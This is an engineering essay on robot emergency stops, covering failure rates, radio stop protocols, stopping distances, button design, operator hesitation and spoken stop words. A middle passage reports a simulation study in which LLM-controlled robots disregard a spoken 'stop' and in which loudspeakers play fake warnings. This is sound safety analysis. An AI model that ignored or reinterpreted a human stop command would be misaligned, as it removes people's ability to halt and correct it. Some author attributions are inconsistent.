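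Adding the three rates assumes that the stop fails if any one part fails, which is true when the button, the controller and the contactors all have to work. The individual figures depend on several other assumptions.

One is that the system detects at least 99% of dangerous faults in the button and the contactors. It finds these faults by comparing the two circuits and checking that the contactors have opened. But it can't detect a contact that has stuck shut until somebody presses the button. If nobody presses it for five years, both pairs of contacts could stick without any warning. The figure therefore depends on somebody testing the button regularly.

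The sum also depends on how often the contactors switch. Their life is measured in operations, not hours, so an engineer converts it to hours using how often the robot is expected to stop. A robot that stops fifty times a shift wears out its contactors much sooner than one that stops once a week.

The assumption that matters most is probably that the two contactors rarely fail together. Suppose a contactor welds shut once in a million hours on average, and the controller checks both once a day. The rate at which both weld independently between two checks is

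λ²T = (10⁻⁶)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

where λ is the failure rate of one contactor and T is the time between checks. Now suppose that one weld in ten has a cause that affects both contactors, such as a short circuit that sends a surge through the pair. The rate of double failures from shared causes is then 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 4,000 times higher. Adding a third identical contactor would barely help, because the same surge would weld that one as well.

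ISO 13849-1 handles shared causes with a checklist of precautions, on which a design must score at least 65 points. The parallel standard IEC 62061 instead uses an estimate of the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, which the Siemens design sets at a conservative 10%. Under IEC 62061, the contactors' estimated failure rate rises from 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the total rises to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. The equipment is identical, so the difference comes entirely from the method. Such a total is reliable to an order of magnitude, but not to two digits.

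### Replacing the wires with messages

Not every mobile robot can trail a cable, so many also have a radio stop button. A remote that transmits only when pressed would be the simplest design, but nobody would notice a flat battery until they needed the button.

A safer remote works like the live circuits in the hardwired button. It sends a message many times a second to confirm that the robot may keep running. When somebody presses the button, the remote sends a stop message instead. The robot stops if it receives that message or if valid messages no longer arrive.

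The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) calls these an active stop and a passive stop in its draft *Requirements for cableless control systems of machinery* (2025). The draft would replace the 2017 edition of IEC 62745, and voting on it closed in February 2026. It lists a flat battery, interference and a remote taken out of range among the possible causes of a passive stop.

Radio messages can go wrong in more ways than a current in a wire, and each message carries extra information to reveal the errors. Ding and colleagues used a protocol called PROFIsafe, which has two protections besides its watchdog:

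- **A sequence number** increases with each message. Suppose a router stores some messages and delivers them late, after the remote's link has failed. Without the numbers, the robot would treat the old messages as permission to keep moving.
- **A checksum**, a number calculated from the contents of the message, reveals damage. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ.

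A message also needs an address so that it affects only the intended robot. The IEC draft favours addresses set permanently at the factory, because users can make mistakes when setting their own. These protections detect accidental errors but not forged commands, since a forger can calculate a correct checksum.

Because the remote and the robot do all the checking, the radio equipment between them needs no safety certificate of its own. Engineers call this a black channel. A bad radio can cause many false stops, but it should almost never keep the robot from stopping when commanded.

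How rarely depends on the checksum. The IEC draft limits the rate of undetected errors to 1% of the function's permitted dangerous failures:

Λ = R × ν × b

Here R is the chance that a damaged message goes undetected, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. If one robot receives 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, and is allowed 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, Λ must be below 10⁻⁸, so R must be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. For ordinary commands, the draft allows an R of just under 10⁻⁸. The stop function needs a far better checksum because it receives so many messages that even very rare errors add up.

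Restoring the link is also a hazard. Suppose the link drops while an operator is pushing a joystick forward, and the robot stops. If the link returned while the joystick was still forward, the robot would start moving again without anyone deciding that it should. Under the IEC draft, the robot must first receive a neutral message, one with no active command for dangerous movement. The operator then has to give the command again.

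The draft requires the remote's safety functions to meet at least PL c and to keep working after any single fault. It also notes that a radio emergency stop cannot be a machine's only emergency stop. That seems right, because a passive stop protects people near a robot that has lost contact with its remote, but doesn't give someone without the remote a way to stop the robot.

### How long the watchdog should wait

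The designer has to decide how long the robot may go without a valid message. In the following example, the remote sends 20 messages a second, one in ten gets lost at random, and the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second.

| Timeout | Lost messages in a row that trigger a stop | False stops | Distance covered before braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 2 | About 650 an hour | 0.15 m |
| 300 ms | 6 | One every 15 hours | 0.45 m |
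| 500 ms | 10 | One every 18 years | 0.75 m |

At 100 milliseconds, the robot would be useless. Going from 300 to 500 milliseconds almost eliminates false stops, at a cost of 30 centimetres.

False stops are more likely on real links, because losses come in bursts. A lorry parked between the remote and the robot may block every message for two seconds, which is long enough to cause a false stop with any of these timeouts. A robot that roams a warehouse also has to switch between wireless access points, which can delay messages. Ding and colleagues kept their humanoid within range of a single access point, which let them use a shorter timeout.

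The distances in the table are for a failed link. When the link is working, the stop message arrives in a few hundredths of a second, and the robot doesn't have to wait for the timeout. The designer should still plan for the full timeout, because a link that drops out occasionally will sometimes do so just as somebody presses the button.

### The Athena tests

A second radio can fill many of the gaps in the first. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote emergency stop with two radios, built at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The robot it stops, also called Athena, is a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The parts for the remote and its receiver cost less than 90 euros.

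The remote sends its state about 20 times a second over two short-range radio systems, Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower system designed for long distances. If the robot receives nothing on any of the three for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors. Fabian and colleagues put the range at about 20 metres with obstacles and over 70 metres without.

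To measure the delay, they switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings.

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, LoRa only, 12 m | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

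At top speed, Athena would travel 19 centimetres during the longest delay with all the radios working, and 40 centimetres with LoRa alone. The longest delays are the ones that matter for safety, and the averages don't show them. Behind the pillar, the average delay was the same as with a clear view, but the longest was nearly four times as long.

The delays are for releasing the stop. Fabian and colleagues timed how long the motor power took to come back on, rather than to cut off, because the voltage in their measuring circuit took a while to fade after a power cut. They argue that a message takes the same time to arrive whatever its content, which is reasonable for the radio link. But a switch stuck in the "on" position would leave the robot powered after a stop command, and timing the return of power is a poor way to detect that fault.

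The tests also stopped well short of the claimed range, and a robot loses the most messages near the limit of the radio's range. Even if all 1,000 switchings in a setting succeeded, the true failure rate there could be as high as about 0.3%. The tests show that a cheap radio stop can be fast, but they do not establish a PFHD, and Fabian and colleagues present the device as a tool for experiments. Athena also has stop buttons on its arm, wired straight to the power switches, so they work even if the microcontroller that handles the remote has crashed.

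Commercial devices have longer ranges and formal certificates. According to Automated Warehouse's *FORT Robotics releases Wireless E-Stop Pro for industrial environments*, FORT Robotics claims a range of 200 metres for its wearable button, which an outside body has certified to SIL 3. The certificate covers only the device, so whoever fits it to a robot still has to assess the robot's contactors and brakes.

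### How far away a person must be

The delays in the chain determine how far a light curtain or similar sensor has to be from the danger. The traditional formula, from ISO 13855, is

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the sensor and the nearest point where the machine could hurt someone. K is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the danger has ended. C allows for how far a hand could reach through the curtain before the curtain reacts.

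K × T is 800 millimetres if the whole system takes 0.5 seconds to stop the machine, and 1,760 millimetres if it takes 1.1 seconds, the estimated worst case for the Siemens humanoid. For a fine curtain that detects objects d millimetres wide, C is 8 × (d − 14), so a curtain that detects a 30-millimetre object adds 128 millimetres to either distance.

The formula has since changed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the version in the 2024 edition:

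S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C and, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, accounts for reaching over and under the curtain as well as through it. Z is a new allowance for factors such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with age. K × T has not changed, so the 800 and 1,760 millimetres still apply, but the final distance may be larger than under the old edition.

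An engineer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements. This is sensible for a machine with consistent brakes, but ten measurements could easily miss the worst case for a humanoid whose stopping time depends on where it is in its step.

The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards the person while they stop. If the person could be coming from any direction, the engineer adds

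S<sub>M</sub> = v₀T − (d/2)t<sub>m</sub>² + (a/2)t<sub>r</sub>²

Here v₀ is the machine's speed when the sensor reacts, d is now its deceleration and t<sub>m</sub> is the time it spends braking. The last term applies when the machine is still accelerating at a rate a during the control system's response time t<sub>r</sub>.

The warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, responds in 0.4 seconds and brakes for one second, so T is 1.4 seconds. If it is not speeding up, S<sub>M</sub> is 2.10 − 0.75 = 1.35 metres, the stopping distance worked out at the start. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 metres in the same time. The robot's scanner therefore has to detect people at least 3.59 metres away, before the other allowances are added. Ignoring the robot's own movement would make this distance more than a third too short.

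ISO does not intend the standard for people who are running, jumping or falling, or for anyone under 14. The standard covers sensors, guards and certain control devices, but does not list emergency stop buttons. A distance for a button would be hard to calculate, because T would have to include the time somebody takes to notice the danger and decide to press it.

### Where to put the buttons

A designer can shorten that time by putting buttons where people will need them. According to ISO 13850, as quoted by IDEC, there should be an emergency stop wherever operators control the machine, unless a risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary. Others may belong at entrances and exits and wherever people load the machine or work on it. Hand-operated buttons should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor.

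These rules suit a machine that stays in one place. A button on a mobile robot moves with the robot, so a person may have to walk towards the danger to press it. Many warehouse robots are also too low to carry a button at 0.6 metres. Buttons on both sides of the robot help. Fixed buttons along the aisles also help, by stopping every robot in the area by radio.

The button must be red, and any background behind it must be yellow. It should have no words on it because, IDEC explains, someone who cannot read them may hesitate. An arrow showing which way to twist the button to release it should be inconspicuous, because a person in a hurry might twist the button instead of pressing it.

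By default, each emergency stop must stop the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only part of the machine when, for example, stopping all of it would create new dangers. People at the button must then be able to tell which part it stops.

### Which robot does this button stop?

A fixed stop button usually makes it obvious whether it is active and which machine it stops, but a portable one does not. Hoist Magazine gives an example involving cranes, in which a passer-by sees an emergency developing and picks up a remote lying beside a machine. They do not know whether the remote is switched on or which machine it belongs to, and may waste seconds pressing its buttons.

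ISO 13850 requires at least one emergency stop to be permanently available on the machine itself. It also requires the maker to prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons on detachable or wireless controls, as IDEC reports. The maker can have the button light up red only when it is active, hide it under a cover when it is inactive, or provide proper storage for the remote.

*Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), from IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, describes two ways the light on a button can fail. A dead button may be lit, so that someone presses it in an emergency and nothing happens, or a live button may be unlit, so that someone loses time looking for another. IFA considers the first fault more serious, at least on a hand-held remote. The system that monitors the light must then be as reliable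 as the emergency stop itself, and must stop the machine if it finds that a dead button is lit.

A light shows that a button is live, but not which of ten identical robots it controls. Putting a large number on each robot and showing the same number on the remote's display would help a trained operator. For everyone else, a portable button that stops all the nearby robots is probably better. Each press loses more work, but nobody has to match numbers while a colleague is in danger.

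The Dutch technology industry association FME (2024) advises that only one wireless controller should be able to control a machine at a time, and that using it must never disable any other emergency stop. Steering and stopping need different rules because two people steering a robot at once could send it somewhere neither intended, while two people can both press stop without conflict.

### When operators press

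A person holding the right button may still hesitate to press it. Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic Safety*, observed this in workshops where professional dancers improvised in close contact with robot arms. One dancer moved an arm by hand, and a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each arm had a person with an emergency stop button watching it.

In one session, a dancer crouched under the moving arm with her back to it, and the arm swung down and touched her. The woman holding the button grimaced and tensed her shoulders, and her hand hovered over the button, but she did not press it. She said afterwards that she had nearly pressed it because she felt uncomfortable, but she believed the dancer was taking the risk on purpose and asked herself, "should I make the decision to shut it down?"

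In the one case where somebody pressed the button, the team had played back a recorded movement on the wrong arm. A dancer was leaning back on cushions, with her prosthetic legs off, and was not expecting to take part. Over about ten seconds, people in the room began to glance at each other and make worried noises, but nobody spoke. The arm then turned and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. About two seconds later, when the arm was close to her thigh, the operator pressed the button and said "sorry".

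The operator had her hand over the button throughout. If she took two seconds to decide whether to press it, the warehouse robot would travel three metres in that time. It would travel only 40 centimetres during the longest radio delay in the Athena tests, so a faster radio would do little for an operator who is still deciding.

These two incidents come from an artistic project, so they cannot show how often operators hesitate. Factory workers may hesitate less, since a robot touching someone's back would rarely be part of the plan. But the incidents show that operators can have a reason not to press the button even if the stop itself is harmless, as ISO requires. The woman with the button worried about spoiling a colleague's performance, and a worker on a production line might worry in the same way about holding up the shift.

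A quick, harmless way to pause the robot would reduce that problem. Athena's remote has a separate button for a soft stop that leaves the motors powered. An operator who is only uneasy could press that one and keep the red button for emergencies. But a frightened person would then have to choose between two buttons, so the red one should work in every case.

Benford and colleagues also discussed whether the button should go to an expert in robots or an expert in dance. A roboticist would know that the arm was playing the wrong recording, and a dancer would know whether a colleague had meant to get so close. Where a job needs both kinds of knowledge, it may be best to give each expert a button and agree beforehand that either may stop the robot without justifying it.

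The operator was not sure she had pressed the button properly, even though the robot froze with a loud clunk. Benford and colleagues suggest that operators practise in advance to learn how the button feels. Regular practice would also give the safety controller a chance to detect a stuck contact at each press.

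## Stopping a robot with one spoken word

A stop word is a single spoken word that halts a robot. It suits jobs that keep the operator busy, because a person can shout "stop" with both hands full and no button within reach. *Normalise or condition?* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) develops spoken commands for small drones that work close to trees, where the operator's hands and eyes are occupied.

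A spoken stop command matters most to people who cannot press a button. A robot arm on a wheelchair may carry a cup towards the face of someone who cannot push it away. Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built a spoken stop for this kind of arm in *VoiceGuard*. But a microphone also picks up every other sound in the room, so the software has to pick out the stop word.

### How a keyword detector works

A keyword detector recognises a handful of words and treats everything else as background, without transcribing speech. It is usually a small neural network. Lin and colleagues' detector runs on the drone's own computer because sending the sound to a ground station would delay the stop command and make it depend on a radio link.

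The software cuts the sound into overlapping 30-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart, and measures how loud each frame is in 40 frequency bands. Ten times a second, the network takes the latest 98 frames, which cover about a second of sound, and gives a probability for each of ten commands, for "some other word" and for "no speech".

One high probability could be a fluke, so the software averages the last three results. The drone acts on a command only if the average exceeds 0.7 twice in a row. The network runs in a few milliseconds, so most of the delay, about 0.2 seconds, comes from waiting for two results that agree.

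### Choosing the threshold

The following figures are illustrative. They show what three thresholds might mean for a warehouse with 50 robots and an eight-hour shift.

| Threshold | Shouts missed | False stops per robot | False stops per shift, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | One every 2 hours | 200 |
| 0.7 | 5% | One every 10 hours | 40 |
| 0.9 | 15% | One every 100 hours | 4 |

At one false alarm per robot every two hours, a fleet of 50 robots has a false stop about every two and a half minutes, though the same rate might be tolerable in a smart speaker at home. With the threshold at 0.9, the fleet runs smoothly, but about one shouted command in seven has no effect.

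Shouting again helps less than it would if misses were independent, because whatever muffled or drowned out the first shout, such as a dust mask or a nearby saw, will probably affect the second one too. If misses were independent, a second shout would cut the miss rate from 15% to about 2%.

Real detectors have a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues tested theirs with the threshold set to allow one false alarm an hour in rotor noise. At that setting, one of their better versions detected 86% of commands when the voice and the rotors were equally loud at the microphone, and 60% when the rotors had ten times the power of the voice. These figures cover all ten commands, not "stop" alone.

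A designer can ease the trade-off between missed commands and false stops by making the robot slow smoothly and hold its position when it detects the stop word. A false stop then delays the robot by only a few seconds, so the designer can set a low threshold for detecting the word. A word that starts the robot needs a high threshold, because a false start can injure somebody.

### Three spoken stops

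VoiceGuard runs two detectors on a laptop. One responds to the phrase "Hey Rudi" and opens a connection to a language model, which turns requests such as "bring the cup up so I can drink" into structured instructions for other software to check. The other responds to "stop" or "pause" at any time and signals the robot arm's controller directly, without needing a wake phrase, internet connection or language model.

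In Xiao and Cossovich's tests, the arm stopped in all 20 trials, though 20 trials are too few to rule out a miss rate of one in ten. The median delay from the end of the word to the arm's last movement was 210 milliseconds. The participants were laboratory members, and the arm ran trained routines at a fixed tray.

Xiao and Cossovich do not give their detector's threshold. They used openWakeWord, a free detection library. The example code in *Python openWakeWord*, an alternative version of the library, reports a detection at any score above 0.5. That is a reasonable starting point for a voice assistant, but the designer of a safety function should choose the threshold from measured rates of missed and false stops. VoiceGuard sensibly rejects new tasks while an interruption is active, but Xiao and Cossovich do not explain what ends the interruption.

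*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends live sound to AssemblyAI, a commercial transcription service, and halts a Universal Robots arm when the transcript contains the word "stop". The command bypasses the language model that plans the arm's task, but it depends on the transcription service. If the connection fails, saying "stop" does nothing unless the designer has made the arm halt when the connection is lost.

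Sangchai and colleagues set no threshold of their own, so what counts as "stop" effectively depends on the service, and an update to the service could change the miss rate without any change to the robot. In their recognition test, three people each said "stop" once, and the service recognised all three. The arm resumes when somebody says "okay", which is much too easy a release for a safety function.

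Jung and Kim (2025), in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN*, built a robot arm that assembles a seven-piece puzzle and halts when someone says "meomchwo", Korean for "stop". Their software sends one-second pieces of sound to Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and accepts a command only if the confidence is above 0.9 and the text is within two edits of the expected word, where an edit adds, removes or changes one character.

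The same rule applies to "sijakhae", the command to start. A confidence threshold of 0.9 makes sense for starting, but with the same threshold for stopping, the arm does not stop for a shout that scores 0.85. The edit rule may also be far too loose. "Meomchwo" is two characters long in Korean script, so if the software compares Korean characters, any two-character word passes. Oh and colleagues do not describe a separate rule for releasing the spoken stop. If "sijakhae" alone restarts the arm, one recognised word is enough to undo an emergency stop.

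If the one-second pieces do not overlap, a word lasting 0.4 seconds will straddle two of them 40% of the time, and neither will contain the whole word. Oh and colleagues report that the system recognised every "meomchwo", but they do not say how many times they tried it. They also write that all the arm's emergency stops take effect within 100 milliseconds, but they give an average of 1.2 seconds for the spoken one. The second figure is much more plausible, because the system collects a second of sound before sending it anywhere.

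### How far the arm travels

People in danger experience the delay from the moment they start to speak, so the duration of the word counts too. If "stop" takes 0.4 seconds to say, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers

distance = 0.5 × (0.4 + delay)

The table applies this to the three systems and to a surgical assistant robot. In *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024) controlled that robot using Whisper on a powerful workstation.

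| System | Reported average or median delay | Delay including the word | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceGuard | 0.21 s | 0.61 s | 0.31 m |
| Korean puzzle arm | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | 0.80 m |
| Surgical assistant | 1.29 s | 1.69 s | 0.85 m |
| STOP/OKAY arm | 1.41 s | 1.81 s | 0.91 m |

The comparison is rough because the four teams measured delay differently. VoiceGuard's delay includes braking, so 0.31 metres is a slight overestimate. The surgical robot's delay ends when the robot begins to respond, so its braking distance must be added. For the Korean and STOP/OKAY arms, it is unclear whether timing began at the start or the end of the word.

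Even so, the local detector is clearly faster than full transcription. But 31 centimetres is still a long way for the arm to travel if it is heading for somebody's face. Slowing the arm to 0.1 metres per second near the user would cut the distance to 6 centimetres, a bigger improvement than any faster detector could provide.

### Noise, including the robot's own

Factory noise masks some sounds more than others. *Speech Interaction in Industrial Noise Scenarios* (Li, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the low rumble of piling can make a recogniser confuse the consonants of "stop" and "start". A designer can avoid this dangerous confusion by choosing a different word for starting. "Stop" is worth keeping because English speakers already shout it in an emergency.

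Li reports that one standard type of neural network lost more than 30% of its accuracy once noise exceeded 60 decibels, roughly the level of ordinary conversation. A simpler recogniser on an industrial robot recognised 94% of commands correctly, but only in noise up to 61 decibels. Oh and colleagues report 94% recognition at 65 to 75 decibels and 87% in louder noise. They also found that recognition fell from over 95% at 1.5 metres from the microphone to 87% at 2 metres. A person shouting at a warehouse robot may be much further away.

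Moving the microphone closer to the mouth helps. *The use of voice control for industrial robots in noisy manufacturing environments* (2008) examined a joinery and proposed a throat microphone. In *Intuitive machine control using speech recognition*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT describes its system, which uses a wireless headset or a fixed microphone, and claims that it works reliably on a noisy factory floor. A headset suits a trained operator, but the woman kneeling in the warehouse aisle is unlikely to be wearing one.

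The robot's own motors may be the loudest thing its microphone picks up. Lin and colleagues trained one detector on clean speech. It recognised 98% of words without background noise, but 61% when the drone's rotors were as loud as the voice, and it mistook every clip of rotor noise alone for a command. A detector trained with recordings of a different drone's rotors recognised 90% of words at the same noise level and mistook about 4% of the noise-only clips for commands.

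When Lin and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the rotor noise from the signal, the detector did better on short test clips but gave about eight false alarms an hour in continuous noise, compared with about one without the subtraction. According to them, subtraction also removes the difference in loudness between a faint word and no word. Giving the network the noise estimate as a separate input avoided most of these false alarms.

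The estimate came from the previous two seconds of sound, so it was briefly wrong whenever the rotors changed speed. In those moments, the methods that relied on it recognised 9 to 16 percentage points fewer commands. This is worrying because a sudden change of speed can make people shout "stop".

A cut wire in a stop button's circuit halts the robot, but a dead microphone produces only silence, which the detector treats the same as nobody speaking. To reveal the fault, the robot could play a short test sound at intervals, with a watchdog that stops the robot if the detector fails to report the sound. Without a check like this, a spoken stop could be out of action for months before anybody noticed.

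### Voices that detectors miss

Speech recognisers work better for some people than others. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026), a study of wake words, notes that researchers have repeatedly found higher error rates for speakers with regional or non-native accents. The study looks for gaps in wake-word detection by sex, age and accent, and tries to reduce them with more varied training data. A robot may therefore miss spoken commands from some of the people working near it much more often than its average miss rate suggests.

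*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found significantly more speech recognition errors in voice commands from older adults with dementia than in those from cognitively healthy adults. The errors were related to loudness, unsteadiness of the voice and the proportion of pauses. The commands were for household devices, such as turning on the bedroom lights. The difference might be smaller for "stop", because a single word leaves less room for pauses, but a care robot's designer would have to measure it.

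In *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested three wake-word detectors on speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the muscles used in speech. They recorded ten Mandarin wake words in a quiet room, with the microphone about 20 centimetres from the person speaking.

| Speakers tested | Training speech | Words missed | False alarms on other speech |
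|---|---|---|---|
| Two without dysarthria | People without dysarthria | 0% | 1.5% |
| Six with dysarthria | People without dysarthria | 37% | 16% |
| Six with dysarthria | Other people with dysarthria added | 19% | 15% |
| Six with dysarthria | Three minutes from each user added | 8% | 6% |

Three minutes of recording is little effort for such a large improvement. But 8% is still about one miss in twelve, in quiet conditions, and the results remained relatively poor for the person whose speech was hardest to understand. *PB-LRDWWS System for the SLT 2024 Low-Resource Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting Challenge* (2024) points out that the neurological disorders that cause dysarthria often cause paralysis as well. The people who most need a spoken stop may therefore be the ones whose commands the system misses most often, so they need another way to stop the robot, such as a switch beside the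 headrest.

Fear changes people's voices. People in noisy places also raise their pitch and stretch their vowels. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not include this effect of noise, because they mixed recorded words with rotor noise on a computer. The published tests of the three systems above don't include frightened shouting either, which is a serious gap because it is the input that matters most.

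Frightened people also repeat themselves. The surgical robot's software calculates an error rate for each known command by counting the words that differ from the transcript and dividing by the number of words in the command. If Whisper transcribes "stop, stop, stop!" as one phrase, the two extra words give the one-word command "stop" an error rate of 200%. The robot would probably ignore the phrase under the rule that Davila and colleagues describe. Checking whether "stop" appears anywhere in the transcript would solve this problem.

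### Televisions and ordinary conversation

A robot listening for "stop" may also hear the word in films, phone calls and sentences about bus stops. Lin and colleagues tested their detectors on recordings of a running drone with a loudspeaker nearby playing speech and other sounds. The detectors reported a command more than 100 times an hour during speech and about once an hour in rotor noise alone. Some of the detections during speech were correct, because the speech contained command words, and the counts cover all ten commands. But knocks, alarms and other sounds without speech also caused 25 to 50 false detections an hour.

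Training the detector on more sounds that it should ignore roughly halved these rates. Lin and colleagues conclude that the drone needs a wake word, so that it acts only on commands that follow a phrase such as "Hey Rudi". This makes sense for "left" and "up" but would be a mistake for "stop", because a frightened person won't remember the phrase, and saying it takes perhaps another second. VoiceGuard's design is better in this respect because it requires the wake phrase for everything except stopping.

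The robot's own voice is easier to deal with. If the robot announces "I will stop at the door", its microphone will pick up the word "stop", which could trigger a false stop. Muting the microphone while the robot speaks would prevent this, but the robot would then miss anyone shouting at that moment. The designer can instead leave "stop" out of the robot's spoken phrases and subtract the robot's speech from the microphone signal, which is possible because the software has the audio it is playing.

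A keyword detector should halt the robot whenever someone says "stop", even in the phrase "don't stop", because a false stop is much less serious than a missed one. Software that interprets whole sentences could avoid that false stop, but it may also keep the robot moving when someone shouts "Don't! Stop!" and the transcript leaves out the punctuation.

### A fixed word or language understanding

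A robot that stops only for a fixed word will miss other warnings that people in danger shout, such as "wait", "no" or "look out". A language model can link all of these to danger, but it can also classify a warning as a false alarm.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested in simulation whether one spoken word could stop a robot. They gave four language models pictures of a home, a task and a transcript of nearby speech, and asked each model to choose the robot's next action. They tried seven sets of instructions about how far to trust the speech. Across all seven, the single word "stop" in the transcript usually failed to halt the robot.

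Steinberg and Gal wanted to prevent false stops caused by someone playing fake warnings through a loudspeaker, but instructions that reduced these stops also made the models ignore real hazards. When instructed to distrust all sound, every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Some models halted less often but kept pausing to acknowledge the warning, which interrupted the robot's work without properly stopping it.

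A keyword detector also makes mistakes, but an engineer can play it 10,000 recordings of "stop" and count the misses. The result does not depend on the robot's current task or the wording of its instructions. Detecting the fixed word should therefore be enough to halt the robot. A language model can be a useful addition, halting the robot for other phrases such as "look out", as long as it cannot cancel a stop that the detector has started.

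### Whose voice should count

A robot would make fewer false stops if it responded only to the voices of authorised users. Speaker recognition does this by comparing a voice with recordings of those users. It would exclude the television, a child playing a prank and most strangers with a loudspeaker. Steinberg and Gal note that this check has to happen before the speech is converted to text, because a transcript doesn't preserve the sound of the voice.

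The speaker check would also exclude the woman in the warehouse aisle if she were a visitor or a new employee. In a home, it might exclude a carer who sees the arm about to hit the user. The robot would also miss more shouts from authorised users, because the speaker check would reject some that the detector had caught. If the detector catches 95% of shouts and the speaker check accepts 90% of those, the robot misses 14.5% of shouts instead of 5%. These figures are again illustrative. The speaker check would probably do worst with a frightened voice, which sounds least like the calm recordings.

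A stop word should work for anyone. The main objection is sabotage, since a stranger could use the word to bring a warehouse to a standstill. But a stranger can also do that by pressing the red emergency stop buttons, and factories accept this risk. If a site has a problem with malicious stops, it makes more sense to find the source of the commands than to restrict who can stop a robot in an emergency.

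Personal recordings can still help without preventing other people from stopping the robot. The robot could run a general detector alongside one trained on its main user's speech, and halt if either responds. Their false stops would add up, so if each detector caused one every ten hours, the robot could have up to one every five hours. For a single wheelchair user with dysarthria, that trade-off seems worthwhile.

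### Why "okay" should not restart the robot

Suppose the STOP/OKAY arm hits somebody, a colleague shouts "stop", and the arm halts. The colleague will probably then ask, "Are you okay?" If the software responds to "okay" anywhere in a sentence, the arm will start moving again while the injured person is still beside it.

Unlike stopping, resuming is safe only if somebody has checked that the danger is over, and hearing a common word doesn't show that anyone has. Mistaking other speech for a resume command is also more dangerous than mistaking it for a stop command, because it can set the robot moving.

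The ISO rule says that a reset must be manual and must not itself restart the machine. A spoken "okay" that restarts the robot breaks both requirements. Ding and colleagues built a humanoid work cell with a stricter procedure. After any stop, the operator must clear the light curtain or release the button, and then acknowledge the stop on a control screen, before the robot can move.

That procedure would be hard on a wheelchair user who cannot reach a screen and whose arm has halted with a cup in front of their mouth. One compromise would use the two words that VoiceGuard already recognises, "pause" and "stop". After "pause", the arm could announce its next movement and wait for the user to confirm it with an unusual phrase. A high recognition threshold and a check of the user's voice would both suit this phrase, because a missed confirmation only delays the arm. After "stop", someone would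 have to press a physical switch to restart the arm, possibly one that the user operates with their head.

### Whether speech can be the emergency stop

ISO's definition requires an emergency stop to be operated by hand, so speech can only supplement it, and the people who build spoken stops mostly treat them that way. Oh and colleagues kept a physical button that disconnects the power. *An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot* calls a voice command that can halt a whole plant an "additional stopping interlock". *Researchers Develop Voice Control for Machining Equipment*, a trade-press article, suggests that a shout of "help!" could shut down a machine, but notes that emergency stop buttons must be within arm's reach of every hazard.

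In surgery, a spoken stop is an appealing replacement for a physical one because both of the operator's hands may be busy. *Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems* considers the risk that a robot told to move until the surgeon says stop will keep going because the surgeon doesn't say the word or the software mishears it. Limiting the length of each movement would help, but no single limit would suit every situation. The paper recommends a separate emergency stop, probably a foot pedal, which leaves the surgeon's hands free and doesn't depend on speech recognition.

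Ding and colleagues had no proven failure rate for the laser-based obstacle stop on their humanoid. They kept it, but left it out of the safety case and claimed no risk reduction from it. A spoken stop should be treated the same way. The designer should place buttons and scanners as if the robot had no microphone, and connect the speech detector so that it can stop the robot but can never release a stop or delay one from another source. Any shout the robot recognises then makes people safer, provided that nobody stands further from a button because they trust the microphone.

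## Commands the robot cannot refuse

An emergency stop button wired to the contactors halts the warehouse robot whatever its software is doing. This makes "stop" a non-refusable command, one that the robot's controller has no means to reject, delay or reinterpret. A supervisor might want other commands to work the same way, for instance to send the robot away from a fire. But the reasons for a non-refusable stop mostly don't apply to commands that make a robot act. The argument runs as follows:

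1. A robot's controller is sometimes wrong to carry on.
2. If it can refuse a stop command, it will probably refuse in some of those cases, because the error that keeps it going also makes the command look mistaken.
3. The controller should therefore have no say over the stop.
4. A command over which the controller has no say works for anyone who can send it, including someone who is mistaken and someone who has stolen the remote.
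5. The only limit on the harm is then what the command can make the robot do.
6. Designers should therefore make a command non-refusable only if it does little harm in the wrong hands.

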